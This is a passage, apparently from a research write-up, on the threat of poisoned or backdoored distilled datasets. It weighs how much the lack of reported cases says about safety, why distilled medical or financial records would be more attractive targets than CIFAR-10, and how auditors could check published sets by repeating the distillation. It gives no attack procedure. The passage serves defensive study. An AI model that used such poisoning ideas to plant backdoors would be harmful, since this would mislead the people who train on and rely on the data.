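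None of this evidence shows how many organisations publish, sell or train on distilled sets, or whether anyone has used a poisoned one against a real target. A confirmed case would show that the threat is practical, but a lack of reported cases would be much weaker evidence of safety. It could mean that few people use distilled sets, that attackers have easier options, or that victims have not noticed.

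The type of data also affects an attacker's incentives. A distilled version of CIFAR-10 is useful mainly to researchers, who can download the original and are unlikely to deploy the resulting model. Distilled medical or financial records would be a more valuable target, and users would find them harder to check because the source data are private. Researchers could start by auditing published sets made from public data, since they can repeat the distillation and compare the results. Finding no backdoors in those sets would be weak evidence that private sets are clean, and auditing private sets would require access to the source records.
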